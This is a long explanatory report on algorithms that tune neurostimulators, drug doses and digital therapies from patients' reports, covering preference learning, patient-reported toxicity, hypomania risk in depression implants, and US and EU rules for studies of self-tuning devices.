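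*P*(*a* over *b*) = Φ((*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)) / (√2 × *σ*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. Statisticians call this a probit model. A logit model replaces the normal curve with 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference in value, and usually gives similar results. Under the probit model, a patient picks the better of two settings 64% of the time if their values differ by half of *σ*, 76% if they differ by *σ* and 92% if they differ by twice *σ*. The algorithm works backwards from the patient's choices to estimate *f*, and a Gaussian process fills in the settings the patient has not tried.

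Asking a patient to choose between two settings removes any error that affects both equally. Someone who always understates discomfort by 1.5 points does so for both settings, so the choice stays the same. Slow changes in how a patient uses the scale also matter little. The effect of a bad day cancels out only if the patient tries both settings on that day. If half of the error variance comes from the day, testing both on the same day makes the comparison about 30% more precise. Some errors remain, such as a tendency to favour whichever setting the patient tried last.

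### Rigidity and preference in Parkinson's disease

*Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Petrucci and colleagues, 2021) compared the stimulation frequencies patients preferred with measurements of their stiffness. Two people with DBS held a motorised handle that turned the forearm and recorded its stiffness. On the first visit, the researchers tested frequencies from 10 to 185 pulses a second in steps of 5. On the second, they tested four preset frequencies, and Bayesian optimisation then chose eight more. After each test, the patient said whether the current or the previous frequency felt better, considering symptoms and side effects.

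Each patient's rigidity was lowest at the highest frequency that they could tolerate or that the researchers tested, which was 155 for one and 185 for the other. But the patients' choices pointed to about 70 and 89, roughly the lowest frequencies that gave most of the benefit. The researchers suggest that higher frequencies had side effects the handle could not measure, such as changes in mood or difficulty finding words. An optimiser that used rigidity alone would have chosen 155 and 185.

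With two patients making 11 choices each, the study cannot determine the preferred frequency precisely. The patients' choices also never had to serve as a safety limit, because a specialist entered every frequency, watched for side effects and could stop the stimulation, and the second visit stayed within the limits found on the first.

### Preferences at home over a year

In *Optimization of Spinal Cord Stimulation Using Bayesian Preference Learning and Its Validation*, Zhao, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021) used the same approach for much longer in five people whose spinal injuries had left them unable to move their legs. At monthly visits, the researchers loaded up to 15 settings into each patient's stimulator. Each day, the patient used one movement setting, did a leg exercise and completed an evening survey comparing that setting with the previous one. The researchers asked for comparisons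 instead of scores because scores drift over time. They also hid the pulse settings from patients and gave reused settings new numbers, so that patients would not recognise one they had preferred before.

Each month, the algorithm used patients' choices so far to pick new frequencies and pulse widths. In a typical set of nine movement settings, six were new and three had already worked well, so patients did not spend the whole month trying new ones. Patients controlled the amplitude themselves and could turn it down if a setting felt too strong.

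The resulting models correctly predicted 71.5% of choices held back from the original data and 65.6% of choices in a new round of tests, compared with 50% for guessing. In the new round, predictions for one patient were worse than guessing. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because patients choose inconsistently between settings of nearly equal value. Accuracy rose to about 72% for comparisons involving each patient's top four settings, which the patients had tested most often.

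Patients moved their legs more with settings they preferred, but among the most preferred settings, movement no longer increased with preference, perhaps because patients also valued comfort, fine control and fewer muscle spasms. Leg movement improved for about seven months and then declined somewhat. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the benefit of the algorithm from that of practice.

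Patients' choices can also go out of date. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* warns that patients' conditions and needs change over time. A year of comparisons may therefore include many that the patient would now make differently.

### Better does not mean acceptable

The probit formula uses only the difference between two values. If every setting became 3 points worse, the differences would stay the same and so would the patient's choices. A patient might prefer one setting because it is comfortable or because it is the less painful of two bad ones, and the algorithm would learn the same thing either way.

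Preferences cannot enforce a safety constraint on their own. A clinician can add a second question, such as whether the patient would be willing to keep the setting for a week. The clinician can also include a reference setting that the patient considers barely acceptable, so that any setting the patient reliably prefers to it should also be acceptable. But the reference has to stay the same, and a patient whose condition changes may come to find it intolerable. In the StageOpt trial of spinal stimulation, the algorithm learned benefit from comparisons but treated safety separately.

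*Personalizing Dual-Target Cortical Stimulation with Bayesian Parameter Optimization* describes a woman with pain after a stroke, whose researchers also tested safety separately from pain relief. On the first day after surgery, they looked for safe ranges of current and found that one setting began to activate her muscles at about 3.5 to 4 milliamps. They also checked recordings from her brain for seizure-like activity. They later used Bayesian optimisation based on her reports of pain relief, so an error in those reports could lead to a setting that worked poorly but was less likely to cause a seizure.

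### Patient-reported toxicity in dose-finding

The main question in dose-finding cancer trials is whether a dose is acceptable, and clinicians have traditionally answered it by grading every side effect. They can measure a low blood count, but they have to interpret what a patient says about nausea or fatigue. The US National Cancer Institute developed a questionnaire called PRO-CTCAE so that patients could rate such symptoms directly. Depending on the symptom, patients rate how often it occurs, how severe it is and how much it interferes with daily life.

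Patients and doctors often disagree about side effects. Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues (2015) compared their reports of six side effects among 1,090 patients in three randomised trials. When patients reported a side effect, doctors failed to record it 41% to 74% of the time, depending on the side effect. Even when patients gave it the highest rating, doctors missed 13% to 50% of cases. A trial dose chosen using only doctors' grades may therefore be hard for patients to tolerate.

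Trials still have reason to use clinicians' assessments. Basch, Jia and colleagues (2009) followed 163 people with lung cancer and found that clinicians' grades better predicted events such as death and emergency visits, while patients' reports better matched their day-to-day health. The two kinds of report seem to measure partly different things.

Lee, Lu and Cheng (2020) proposed a version of the continual reassessment method that uses both. The investigators define a dose-limiting toxicity from the clinicians' grades and another from the patients' reports, and set a target rate for each. The model estimates the highest acceptable dose by each standard, and the trial uses the lower of the two:

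recommended dose = min(*x*C, *x*P).

Suppose the targets are 25% for clinician-graded toxicity and 35% for patient-reported toxicity, and the trial has produced these estimates.

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded by clinicians | 4% | 9% | 16% | 25% | 38% |
| Reported by patients | 10% | 21% | 34% | 50% | 64% |

The clinicians' grades point to dose 4 and the patients' reports to dose 3, so the next patients get dose 3, the lower of the two. With the same data, adding the patients' reports can lower the dose or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Few trials have used patients' reports to set the dose this way, so evidence on how much this would lower doses comes mainly from simulations.

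Taking the lower dose also limits the harm if patients play down side effects for fear of losing their place in a trial, because the clinicians' curve still caps the dose. It does not correct for overstated toxicity. People with advanced cancer often have severe fatigue before they take the drug, and the questionnaire does not ask about its cause. If 15% of patients would report a toxicity anyway and the drug causes one in 20% of the rest, the observed rate is 32%, close to the 35% target. The dose would then stop rising although the drug harms only about one patient in five. Investigators can reduce this error by asking about symptoms before treatment and counting only those that get worse.

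### Therapy for chronic pain

Algorithms that learn from patients' reports have gone furthest in behavioural care, where a single wrong decision seldom does much harm. Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, randomised 278 people with chronic back pain to two forms of cognitive behavioural therapy. One group had ten weekly 45-minute phone sessions with a therapist. For the other, a reinforcement learning program recommended a full session, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from the therapist each week. It based each recommendation on the progress patients reported in daily automated phone calls, which also collected their step counts.

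After three months, disability scores on a 24-point scale were 0.72 points better with the program than with full weekly sessions (confidence interval: 2.06 points better to 0.62 worse). This was enough to show that the program's patients did about as well as the others. After six months, 37% of the program's patients had a meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of those who had full weekly sessions. The program used less than half as much therapist time.

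The designers protected patients mainly by choosing which actions the program could take. If a patient overstated their progress one week, the worst immediate result was that they got a recorded message when a conversation would have been better, and the program could correct this the following week. None of the three options was dangerous for most people with back pain, whereas the same error rate could be fatal in a system that controlled opioid doses.

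The main outcomes were also patients' reports, and patients knew which kind of therapy they had. Those who enjoyed the daily contact might have given more favourable answers to both the program and the researchers, making the program appear to work better than it did.

### Prompts to brush teeth

Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, replaces the patient's report with a sensor. An electronic toothbrush records how long and how well the user brushes, and every morning and evening a learning algorithm decides whether to send a message encouraging them to brush. It takes into account the time of day, the past week's brushing, the number of recent messages and whether the user opened the app the day before. A penalty for frequent messages makes the algorithm less likely to send so many that users get annoyed and ignore them.

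The first trial enrolled 98 people, according to BiotechHunter's *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*. The algorithm chose at random whether to send each prompt, with a probability it adjusted as it learned. The designers kept that probability between 20% and 80%, so nobody received every prompt or none. This also left enough variation for the researchers to measure the prompts' effect afterwards.

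Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the safeguards in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*. Before the trial, the team listed possible faults, ranked them by how badly they could affect participants or the data, and set up automatic alerts. They also prepared fallbacks, such as having the program continue with its last working version if an update failed.

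Such checks can catch a broken data connection or a flood of messages, but not an algorithm that runs correctly but has learned something unhelpful. This matters little when the algorithm only sends toothbrushing prompts. A stimulator or drug pump would also need a rule that returned patients to an earlier setting if they got worse, even if the software had no fault.

The researchers have since let the app adjust when it sends prompts. Gullapalli (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found that adaptive timing gave better coverage than fixed times based on what users had entered. A second trial, with a planned enrolment of 230 people, is testing the new timing. Its control group gets ordinary instruction and feedback without the personalised coaching (Tundra Space, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*), so it should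 show whether the whole coaching programme improves brushing, which the first trial was not designed to do.

### A depression implant built on one patient's ratings

In depression, no sensor can replace the patient's report so directly. Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, used a patient's reports to find a brain signal, then used that signal to control her stimulator. The patient was a 36-year-old woman whose severe depression had not responded to several drug combinations or to electroconvulsive therapy.

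Surgeons first placed ten temporary electrodes in the patient's brain. Over ten days she rated her symptoms 335 times, and the researchers looked for brain activity that distinguished her worse periods from her better ones. Fast activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, distinguished them with 77% accuracy. The researchers then implanted a responsive neurostimulator of the kind used for epilepsy. Whenever it detected this activity, it sent a six-second burst of current to another region, where stimulation had relieved her symptoms.

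To deal with error, the researchers collected many ratings, grouped them into two broad states so that small differences in score mattered less, and used recordings made at least an hour after any stimulation. They also chose a current of 1 milliamp, which the patient could not feel. At 2 milliamps she noticed the stimulation, and on some trials her symptoms improved less or got worse.

The patient's score on a 60-point depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days of treatment, and to below 10, which counts as remission, several months later. Improvement this fast is unusual for treatment-resistant depression, but expectation could have contributed to it. The result comes from a single patient with no control period, and the clinicians sometimes knew when stimulation was on.

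The device also had a fixed limit of 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes of stimulation. The researchers added it because evening stimulation disturbed her sleep. She reached the limit on 81% of days, on average at about 19:40. On those days she received the same number of bursts, and the brain signal affected only their timing. We therefore cannot tell from her recovery whether bursts timed by the signal worked better than 300 bursts spread evenly over the day.

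### Later trials in depression

*Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* found only five such studies published between 2021 and 2024, each with one to five participants. They covered depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and binge eating. Other groups are still looking for signals to guide treatment. Fleeting and colleagues describe a trial of 26 people with depression in which slow rhythmic activity near one of the electrodes was associated with depression and tracked brief changes in anxiety.

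In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University announced results from six patients treated for depression with a closed-loop system called DeepAxtiv. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients into remission* (2026) reports that all six responded within one to eight weeks. The team compared this with an international average response rate of 54%. Six responses out of six are compatible with a true rate as low as 54%, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial had no control group, and the team has not disclosed which depression scale it used. One patient's symptoms changed markedly when the stimulator was switched off and eased when it was switched back on, but the report mentions no blinding.

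Earlier research gives reason for caution about such results. *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Widge, Malone and Dougherty, 2018) reviews trials of constant stimulation in the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, neighbouring regions involved in reward. In an early study without a control group, 8 of 15 patients responded. In the randomised trial that followed, clinicians first searched for settings that quickly improved each patient's mood. After 16 weeks, 3 of 15 patients had responded with the stimulator on, and 2 of 14 with it off.

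A European trial spent up to a year adjusting the settings before the blinded comparison. When researchers secretly turned off the stimulation, patients who had responded got worse, but non-responders did not. The trials differed in other ways too, but the contrast between them fits Nagrale and colleagues' observation that immediate effects on mood do not consistently predict long-term benefit. An algorithm that looked for the setting with the best rating after ten minutes could repeat the first trial's approach more quickly.

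### When crossing the limit feels good

A good mood during stimulation may also be a sign of hypomania, a side effect that can make people sleep less, talk more and become overfamiliar. Widge and colleagues report that it occurs in up to half of patients at some point during stimulation of the ventral capsule and striatum, even in people with no history of it. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* gives an estimate of 4% for stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease.

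Most safety signals get worse as a patient approaches the limit, but reported wellbeing can improve. Suppose an algorithm must keep wellbeing at 5 out of 10 or higher, and wellbeing is assumed to change by at most 4 points per milliamp. To find how many milliamps it may move beyond a tested setting, the algorithm subtracts 5 from the wellbeing reported at that setting and divides by 4, as in safe optimisation. In the table, the reports are treated as exact.

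| Current (mA) | Reported wellbeing | Margin above 5 | Largest next increase (mA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 9 | 4 | 1.0 |

If the patient becomes hypomanic at about 3 milliamps, the algorithm takes its largest steps at the point where it should stop. More reports would only reduce its uncertainty without correcting this error. Asking which current the patient prefers would not help either, because the patient would probably choose the higher one. The patient is accurately reporting how the current feels, but the mistake is using that report as the safety signal.

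The risk depends on the algorithm's objective. An optimiser that maximises wellbeing may keep raising the current after the depression has lifted. Scangos and colleagues used a device that delivered a fixed burst when it detected a signal of depression, so it should deliver fewer bursts as the patient recovers. This is safer if the signal falls with recovery. But the researchers trained the detector to distinguish more depression from less, and it has no category for a mood that is too high.

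### Limits that do not depend on the patient's mood

With an upper limit on reported wellbeing, the algorithm could treat a score of 9 as a warning and lower the current. This might reduce treatment for someone who has just recovered from years of depression and has good reason to report a 9. The patient may also learn that high scores reduce the current and start reporting a 7.

A wrist sensor can estimate sleep and activity, which often change in hypomania, without asking the patient about mood. A patient who sleeps four hours a night and reports feeling wonderful needs a call from the clinic. But travel, a new baby or a new job can produce similar readings, so they are better grounds for a check than for an automatic diagnosis.

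Nagrale and colleagues propose reaction time as an objective measure, using a task where patients must suppress a tempting wrong answer. In earlier experiments, stimulation shortened reaction times within seconds. In simulation, their search found the best electrode contact about 80% of the time, and it would take a few hours. However, nobody has shown that reaction time reveals hypomania, and a hypomanic patient might also respond quickly.

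Relatives see the patient every day and may notice overspending or rapid speech that the patient considers normal. But Widge and colleagues note that family, friends and even psychiatrists tend to attribute any change in a patient's mental state to the device. Suppose hypomania is present in 10% of months, and a relative raises the alarm in 80% of those months and 20% of the others. Only about 31% of the alarms would be correct. That is enough to justify a clinical interview and a pause on further increases in the meantime, but cutting the current after every alarm would often take effective treatment away from a patient who is well.

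A clinician can also cap the current. Hypomania becomes more likely with stronger stimulation, so a cap should reduce the risk even if every patient report is misleading. But the right cap is difficult to choose. *Predictors of Hypomania During Ventral Capsule/Ventral Striatum Deep Brain Stimulation* found that hypomania was less common in men and varied with the electrode contact in use, but Widge and colleagues conclude that it remains hard to predict. The clinician therefore has to raise the cap in small steps and wait long enough at each one for a delayed effect to appear.

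### Overruling the patient

All these remedies let someone reduce or withhold a current that the patient says is working. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* discusses a case from a 2012 medical paper in which a man's mood rose with the voltage of his stimulator. He and his doctors agreed on a moderate level, but when he later asked for more to feel a little happier, they refused. The article raises the question of who should decide, the doctors or the person whose brain it is.

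The patient has a strong claim, because nobody else feels the effect of the current and doctors do not normally treat happiness in people without implants. Clinicians who have known someone only as depressed may mistake recovery for illness. They may also measure the wrong thing. In another published case, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder was very happy with her stimulator although her symptoms had not improved. An algorithm that minimised her symptom score would have moved her away from a setting she valued.

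Hypomania weakens this claim because it can impair the judgement behind the request. A patient may want a higher current today and, after the episode, regret the money they spent or the relationships they damaged. If the current created the wish for more current, it is unclear whether granting that wish respects what the patient wants.

Patients and clinicians can settle some of this while the patient is well and the current is moderate. They can agree on the highest current allowed, the warning signs that matter to this patient, and which relative the clinic may call. The clinician then enforces a limit that the patient helped choose, although the patient may still object to it later.

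The device can also treat requests for less current differently from requests for more. A report of discomfort should be enough to lower the current to an agreed level, because a mistaken reduction is usually easy to reverse. Raising it above the agreed maximum should require an examination and some time at the present level, not just a report of feeling well. A patient who still wants more after several weeks of normal sleep has a stronger case than one who asks on the day of an increase.

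## What is required before an algorithm may explore on people in a study

In the United States, the sponsor of a study (the company or researcher responsible for it) needs approval from an ethics board, and usually from the Food and Drug Administration, before testing a stimulator that runs an algorithm regulators have not authorised. A patient and a clinician can agree on the highest current the stimulator may deliver, but their agreement does not replace these approvals.

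### Significant risk and the device exemption

An investigational device exemption (IDE) is the FDA's permission to use an unapproved device in a clinical study. A sponsor has to apply for one if the device poses significant risk, which the FDA's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (2020) regulations define as a potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare. The definition names implants, life-supporting devices and devices important for treating disease, and also covers any other device with the same potential.

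The risk assessment is based on how researchers will use the device in the study, so a stimulator already on the market can pose significant risk when they load an unauthorised algorithm onto it. The sponsor first judges whether the risk is significant, the ethics board can disagree, and the FDA has the final say. Studies without significant risk still need ethics approval, informed consent and monitoring, but the sponsor does not have to apply to the FDA.

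The application includes results from earlier laboratory, animal and human studies, along with an investigational plan. FDA's *Changes or Modifications During the Conduct of a Clinical Investigation* (2001) lists the plan's parts: the study's purpose, the protocol, a risk analysis, a description of the device, monitoring procedures, labelling, consent materials and details of the ethics boards. The risk analysis is harder to write for a learning algorithm because it has to cover settings the algorithm might choose months later.

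The FDA must respond to an application for an investigational device exemption (IDE) within 30 days, or the application counts as approved, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA Innovation Pathway and Extension of Comment Period on Medical Device 510K* (2011). The approval letter sets the number of participants and sites, so the agency can let a sponsor treat a few people and report back before enrolling more. Since 2012, US law has barred the FDA from refusing an IDE solely because the study is too weak to support a later marketing application. Approval therefore reflects a judgement about the risk to participants and is not evidence that the study can show whether the device works.

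### Ethics review, monitoring and stopping rules

The ethics board, which US regulations call an institutional review board, must find that the risks are as low as a sound study design allows, and that they are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the knowledge the study may produce. The board counts only the risks of the research, not those of treatment that participants would receive anyway. ADAPT-PD, the home trial of adaptive DBS, enrolled people who already had electrodes, so the surgery was not a research risk. If surgeons implant electrodes for the study, the board must count the risks of the surgery too.

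Many trials also have a data monitoring board, a group of independent clinicians and statisticians who review the results as they come in. US regulations require one only for emergency research on people who cannot consent, so in most small device studies the sponsor decides whether to appoint one. Every sponsor must investigate unanticipated serious harms immediately. If the sponsor concludes that a harm shows an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected part of the study within five working days of that conclusion and within 15 working days of first hearing of the harm.

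Sponsors must also report such harms to the FDA within ten working days, according to the NIH Clinical Center. A serious harm is unanticipated if the plan did not identify its nature, severity or frequency. Whether a harm must be reported therefore depends partly on how the sponsor describes the expected harms. If the plan lists seizures in 1% of participants, a rate of 10% is unanticipated, but if it lists seizures without a rate, the sponsor could argue that all of them were anticipated.

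A stopping rule avoids that argument by stating in advance which results will pause the study. Suppose 15 people will use a new algorithm. The table gives the chance that the study pauses under each of two rules.

| True share of patients seriously harmed | Pause after the first harm | Pause after the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 1% |
| 5% | 54% | 17% |
| 20% | 96% | 83% |

In a first study of an algorithm that explores, pausing after one serious harm is probably better than waiting for a second. This will often interrupt a study of a fairly safe algorithm, but the investigators can resume if they find that something else caused the harm. If they wait for a second harm, an algorithm that injures one patient in five has a 17% chance of finishing its study without a pause.

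### The route for drugs

To test an unapproved drug, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The study may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a hold, but it also needs ethics approval and participants' consent. A new algorithm for an insulin pump normally goes through the process for devices, even though the insulin is what could injure the patient.

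Drug regulations explicitly allow an early-phase protocol to give the method for determining the dose instead of the dose itself. A trial using the continual reassessment method can therefore begin before anyone knows what dose the tenth patient will take. The sponsor must amend the protocol before giving anyone a higher dose or longer treatment than it allows. The sponsor can proceed once the FDA has received the amendment and the ethics board has approved it, without waiting for the FDA's approval.

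### When retuning counts as a change to the plan

The device rules are less explicit. The current text of 21 CFR 812.35 (eCFR, *Supplemental applications*) sets out four ways to depart from an approved plan.

| Route | What it covers | When the sponsor informs the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Any change that does not qualify for another route | Before making it |
| Five-day notice | Insignificant device changes prompted by information from the study, and protocol changes that do not affect the validity of the data, the balance of risk and benefit, the soundness of the plan, or participants' rights, safety or welfare | Within five working days of making it |
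| Annual report | Minor changes to matters such as monitoring, labelling or consent forms | In the yearly report |
| Emergency | Departures that protect a participant's life or physical wellbeing | Within five working days of learning of it |

Congress created the five-day route in 1997 to spare sponsors delays over modest improvements. Neither the regulation nor the 2001 guidance mentions algorithms that retune themselves, so the answer depends on what the approved plan contains. A self-tuning algorithm can be written as

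next setting = *A*(all settings tried and results so far), chosen from a permitted set *X*.

If the plan specifies the algorithm *A* and the set *X* of settings it may choose, the algorithm is following the plan when it picks a new setting from *X*. Researchers change the plan if they alter *A* or enlarge *X*. Drug regulations support this reading by analogy, since a new dose requires an amendment only if it goes beyond the protocol.

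The FDA guidance also gives the example of a manufacturer that changed the mode in which it shipped an investigational pacemaker to the one investigators used most. FDA lists this as a device change made under the five-day route. The investigators had presumably already been selecting that mode for their patients, and the guidance does not describe their choices as changes to the plan.

Treating every new setting as a device change would also be unworkable. The outer loop in Grado and colleagues' simulation picked new settings every 20 seconds, or 4,320 times a day. The sponsor would have to finish testing each one before the algorithm could use it, and then send the FDA a notice.

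But the formula alone is too permissive, because a program that retrains a neural network every night is still a fixed function of its past data, even if nobody can predict what it will do after a month. The plan's risk analysis therefore has to cover everything the algorithm could end up doing. Under the guidance, the sponsor similarly needs prior approval when people change a device in a way that introduces a new type of risk.

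Suppose a plan allows currents up to 3 milliamps and pulse widths up to 120 microseconds, but the risk analysis that the FDA relied on considered the two maximums only separately. If the algorithm selects both at once, it delivers far more charge per pulse than anyone assessed, even though each setting is within its limit. A cap on charge per pulse would prevent this.

The rules would probably apply as follows to a stimulator with an approved range of 1 to 3 milliamps, though the FDA could disagree in a particular case.

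| Event | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The algorithm moves from 2 to 2.25 milliamps | Carries out the plan |
| The algorithm revises its estimate of the patient's comfort curve by the approved formula | Carries out the plan |
| Researchers add a weekly safety call | Five-day notice |
| Researchers fix a software fault without adding a new type of risk | Five-day notice, after testing |
| Researchers raise the maximum to 3.5 milliamps | Prior approval |
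| Researchers replace the algorithm with one that works on a different principle | Prior approval |
| Researchers enrol more patients than the FDA approved | Prior approval |

Lowering the maximum for everyone is harder to classify. The guidance generally allows sponsors to use the five-day route for protocol changes that increase safety, but a much lower maximum could make the treatment ineffective and the results hard to interpret. A sponsor can avoid the problem by stating in the original plan when and by how much the maximum will fall. Makers of devices already on sale can use change control plans in a similar way.

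Retuning may lead to a finding that changes the plan, even when the retuning itself does not. For example, if it shows that patients tolerate a setting much less well than expected, the guidance calls for a supplementary application explaining that the balance of risk and benefit has changed.

### What the protocol should fix in advance

The regulations do not list the numbers that a protocol for an exploring algorithm must contain. A workable plan needs at least a permitted range, a maximum step, a minimum wait between steps, signals that stop the search and a list of people who can halt it. Tan and colleagues' published protocol for CURATE.AI, which adjusts chemotherapy based on each patient's own results, includes most of these. The last column gives an invented equivalent for a brain stimulator.

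| | CURATE.AI protocol | Stimulator example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 50% to 100% of the standard dose, which the doctor can narrow | 1 to 3 milliamps |
| Largest step | Half the standard dose, as a consequence of the range | 0.25 milliamps upwards, any size downwards |
| Wait | One three-week treatment cycle | Two weeks before each increase |
| Stopping signal | After a serious toxicity outside the blood system, the next dose must be lower | Discomfort of 7 or more, a seizure, or two nights of very short sleep |
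| Who can intervene | The doctor can overrule any recommendation | The patient, the clinician or the device itself |

The range, step and wait together set the fastest possible escalation:

shortest time to the maximum = (range / step) × wait.

If the stimulator's current can change by at most 0.25 milliamps every two weeks, it takes at least 16 weeks to cover the 2-milliamp range from lowest to highest. This limit holds even if the algorithm's model of the patient is badly wrong. Allowing steps of 1 milliamp would cut the time to four weeks, but the current could then jump from a comfortable level to a harmful one.

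CURATE.AI's range allows a patient to go from half the standard dose to the full dose in one step. This is less worrying than it would be with an untested drug, because oncologists already give the full dose. A protocol should also include a signal for too little treatment and the dose the patient returns to.

It also has to specify what happens when a report is missing and which version of the software is in use. Allowing the investigator to stop the algorithm is not enough if the patient is at home at night and the investigator is asleep. The patient needs a way to switch back to a familiar setting without calling anyone, as participants in ADAPT-PD had.

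### Guidance on adaptive and Bayesian trials

FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. It defines an adaptive design as one that allows planned changes to the trial based on an interim analysis of participants' data. The protocol must describe the possible changes before the trial starts.

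Planning matters partly because looking at results early can produce false findings. The draft warns that researchers who change the size of a trial after seeing the estimated effect, and then analyse the results in the ordinary way, can more than double the chance of declaring an ineffective treatment effective. It therefore advises sponsors to limit the number and complexity of adaptations in confirmatory trials, whose results support an application for approval.

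The draft gives early exploratory trials more freedom by letting their protocols state general principles for adaptation instead of an exact rule. In a dose-escalation trial, for example, investigators may need to weigh the model's recommendation against toxicities too mild to count as dose-limiting. This flexibility is meant to leave room for human judgement. It would be a poor reason to leave a stimulator's automatic rule unspecified, since no investigator reviews each setting before the patient receives it.

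A trial of a self-tuning device is not necessarily an adaptive trial in this sense. If researchers randomly assign 100 people to tuning by an algorithm or by a clinician, each patient's treatment changes while the design of the trial stays fixed. The distinction is less clear if the algorithm begins treating each new patient using what it learned from earlier ones. The fiftieth patient's treatment is then better informed than the first patient's, and the trial's average result does not describe either treatment. Researchers can avoid this by freezing the shared part of the algorithm before a confirmatory trial.

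ICH members endorsed the draft E20 guideline for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) reports that the ICH Assembly adopted only one final guideline in June 2026, an annex on good clinical practice, so E20 remained a draft after that meeting. The Assembly scheduled its next meeting for 17 and 18 November. Eglovitch's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026) reports that drug companies have objected to having to justify an adaptive design, which they say takes more effort than justifying a conventional one.

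Regulators have also not fully agreed on E20's section about Bayesian methods. The FDA set out its own position in another draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026). It mostly covers using these methods to draw a trial's main conclusion about whether a drug is safe and effective. Under the draft, sponsors should justify their starting assumptions, define success in advance and study how often the design would give wrong answers. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, adds that sponsors need to make their calculations transparent enough for regulators to review.

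The FDA draft lists the continual reassessment method and BOIN among the designs that sponsors have proposed for cancer dose-finding, but it does not specify what probability of harming the next patient is acceptable. Investigators and ethics boards must still set that limit for each trial.

Both drafts are non-binding and concern drugs and biological products. The FDA issued separate guidance on Bayesian device trials in 2010 and on adaptive device studies in 2016. The E20 principle of specifying adaptations in advance applies equally to a stimulator. A sponsor who adopts it can more easily show that retuning follows the plan.

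### The European rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a sponsor applies to each country where the study will take place. Implanted stimulators belong to the highest risk class, so the sponsor has to wait for authorisation. Once a country accepts the application as complete, it has 45 days to decide, or 65 if it consults experts. A negative opinion from an ethics committee can block the study. For the lowest-risk devices, the study can start as soon as the application is complete, unless the ethics committee objects.

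Under the regulation, the sponsor must notify the countries of any later change to the study that is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety, health or rights, or on the reliability of the data, and must generally wait at least 38 days before making it. Raising a stimulator's maximum current would almost certainly count as such a change. An algorithm that follows an approved rule to choose a setting from an approved range would not be modifying the study, by the same reasoning as in the US, although the regulation has no separate provision for self-tuning algorithms. If the sponsor halts the study for safety reasons, it must inform the countries within 24 hours.

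The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds little to these requirements at the study stage. It exempts research and testing done before an AI system goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Real-world tests of high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing must meet conditions that include consent and a testing plan. As adopted, the Act left tests of products such as medical devices to existing product laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the Act's testing provisions to these products. With or without this change, a sponsor would need authorisation under the device rules.

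### Is tuning for one patient treatment or research?

All these rules apply to studies. Some developers and clinicians might argue that an algorithm tuning one patient's device is not conducting a study at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A clinician who raises a patient's current in steps to find a good setting is providing treatment.
2. An algorithm that tries settings on one patient does the same thing for the same purpose.
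3. An activity is research only if its design is meant to produce knowledge that applies beyond the patient.
4. The algorithm uses what it learns only for that patient.
5. So the tuning is treatment, and the rules on research do not apply.

Two influential US texts define research by its purpose. The Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979, defines practice as interventions designed solely to improve an individual patient's wellbeing, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge, and adds that a procedure is not research merely because it is new or different. The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people, likewise defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

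Clinicians explore when they program a stimulator, without an ethics board reviewing each appointment. If an algorithm could explore more safely than this cruder method, it would be unreasonable to require an elaborate study only for the algorithm.

The comparison with a clinician is only partly right. A clinician tests a few settings while watching the patient and can stop for a reason that no sensor records, such as a frightened expression. An algorithm may test hundreds of settings, many of them while the patient is at home. It may also choose a setting that its model predicts will be worse than the current one, because the result would be informative. It is hard to say that such a setting, by itself, has a reasonable expectation of success.

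A defender can reply that the whole search should be judged, since a patient may gain from a few bad days that lead to a better year. This is a fair reply if the numbers support it. The search benefits the patient only if

(daily gain afterwards) × (days of use) > (daily loss during the search) × (days of searching).

If a patient is 1 point less comfortable than before during a ten-day search and 0.5 points more comfortable afterward, the patient needs 20 days of the improvement to make up for the search. If the patient's condition changes after two weeks and the search has to begin again, the patient is worse off overall. Researchers therefore need evidence of how long the gains last, and it has to come from studying other patients.

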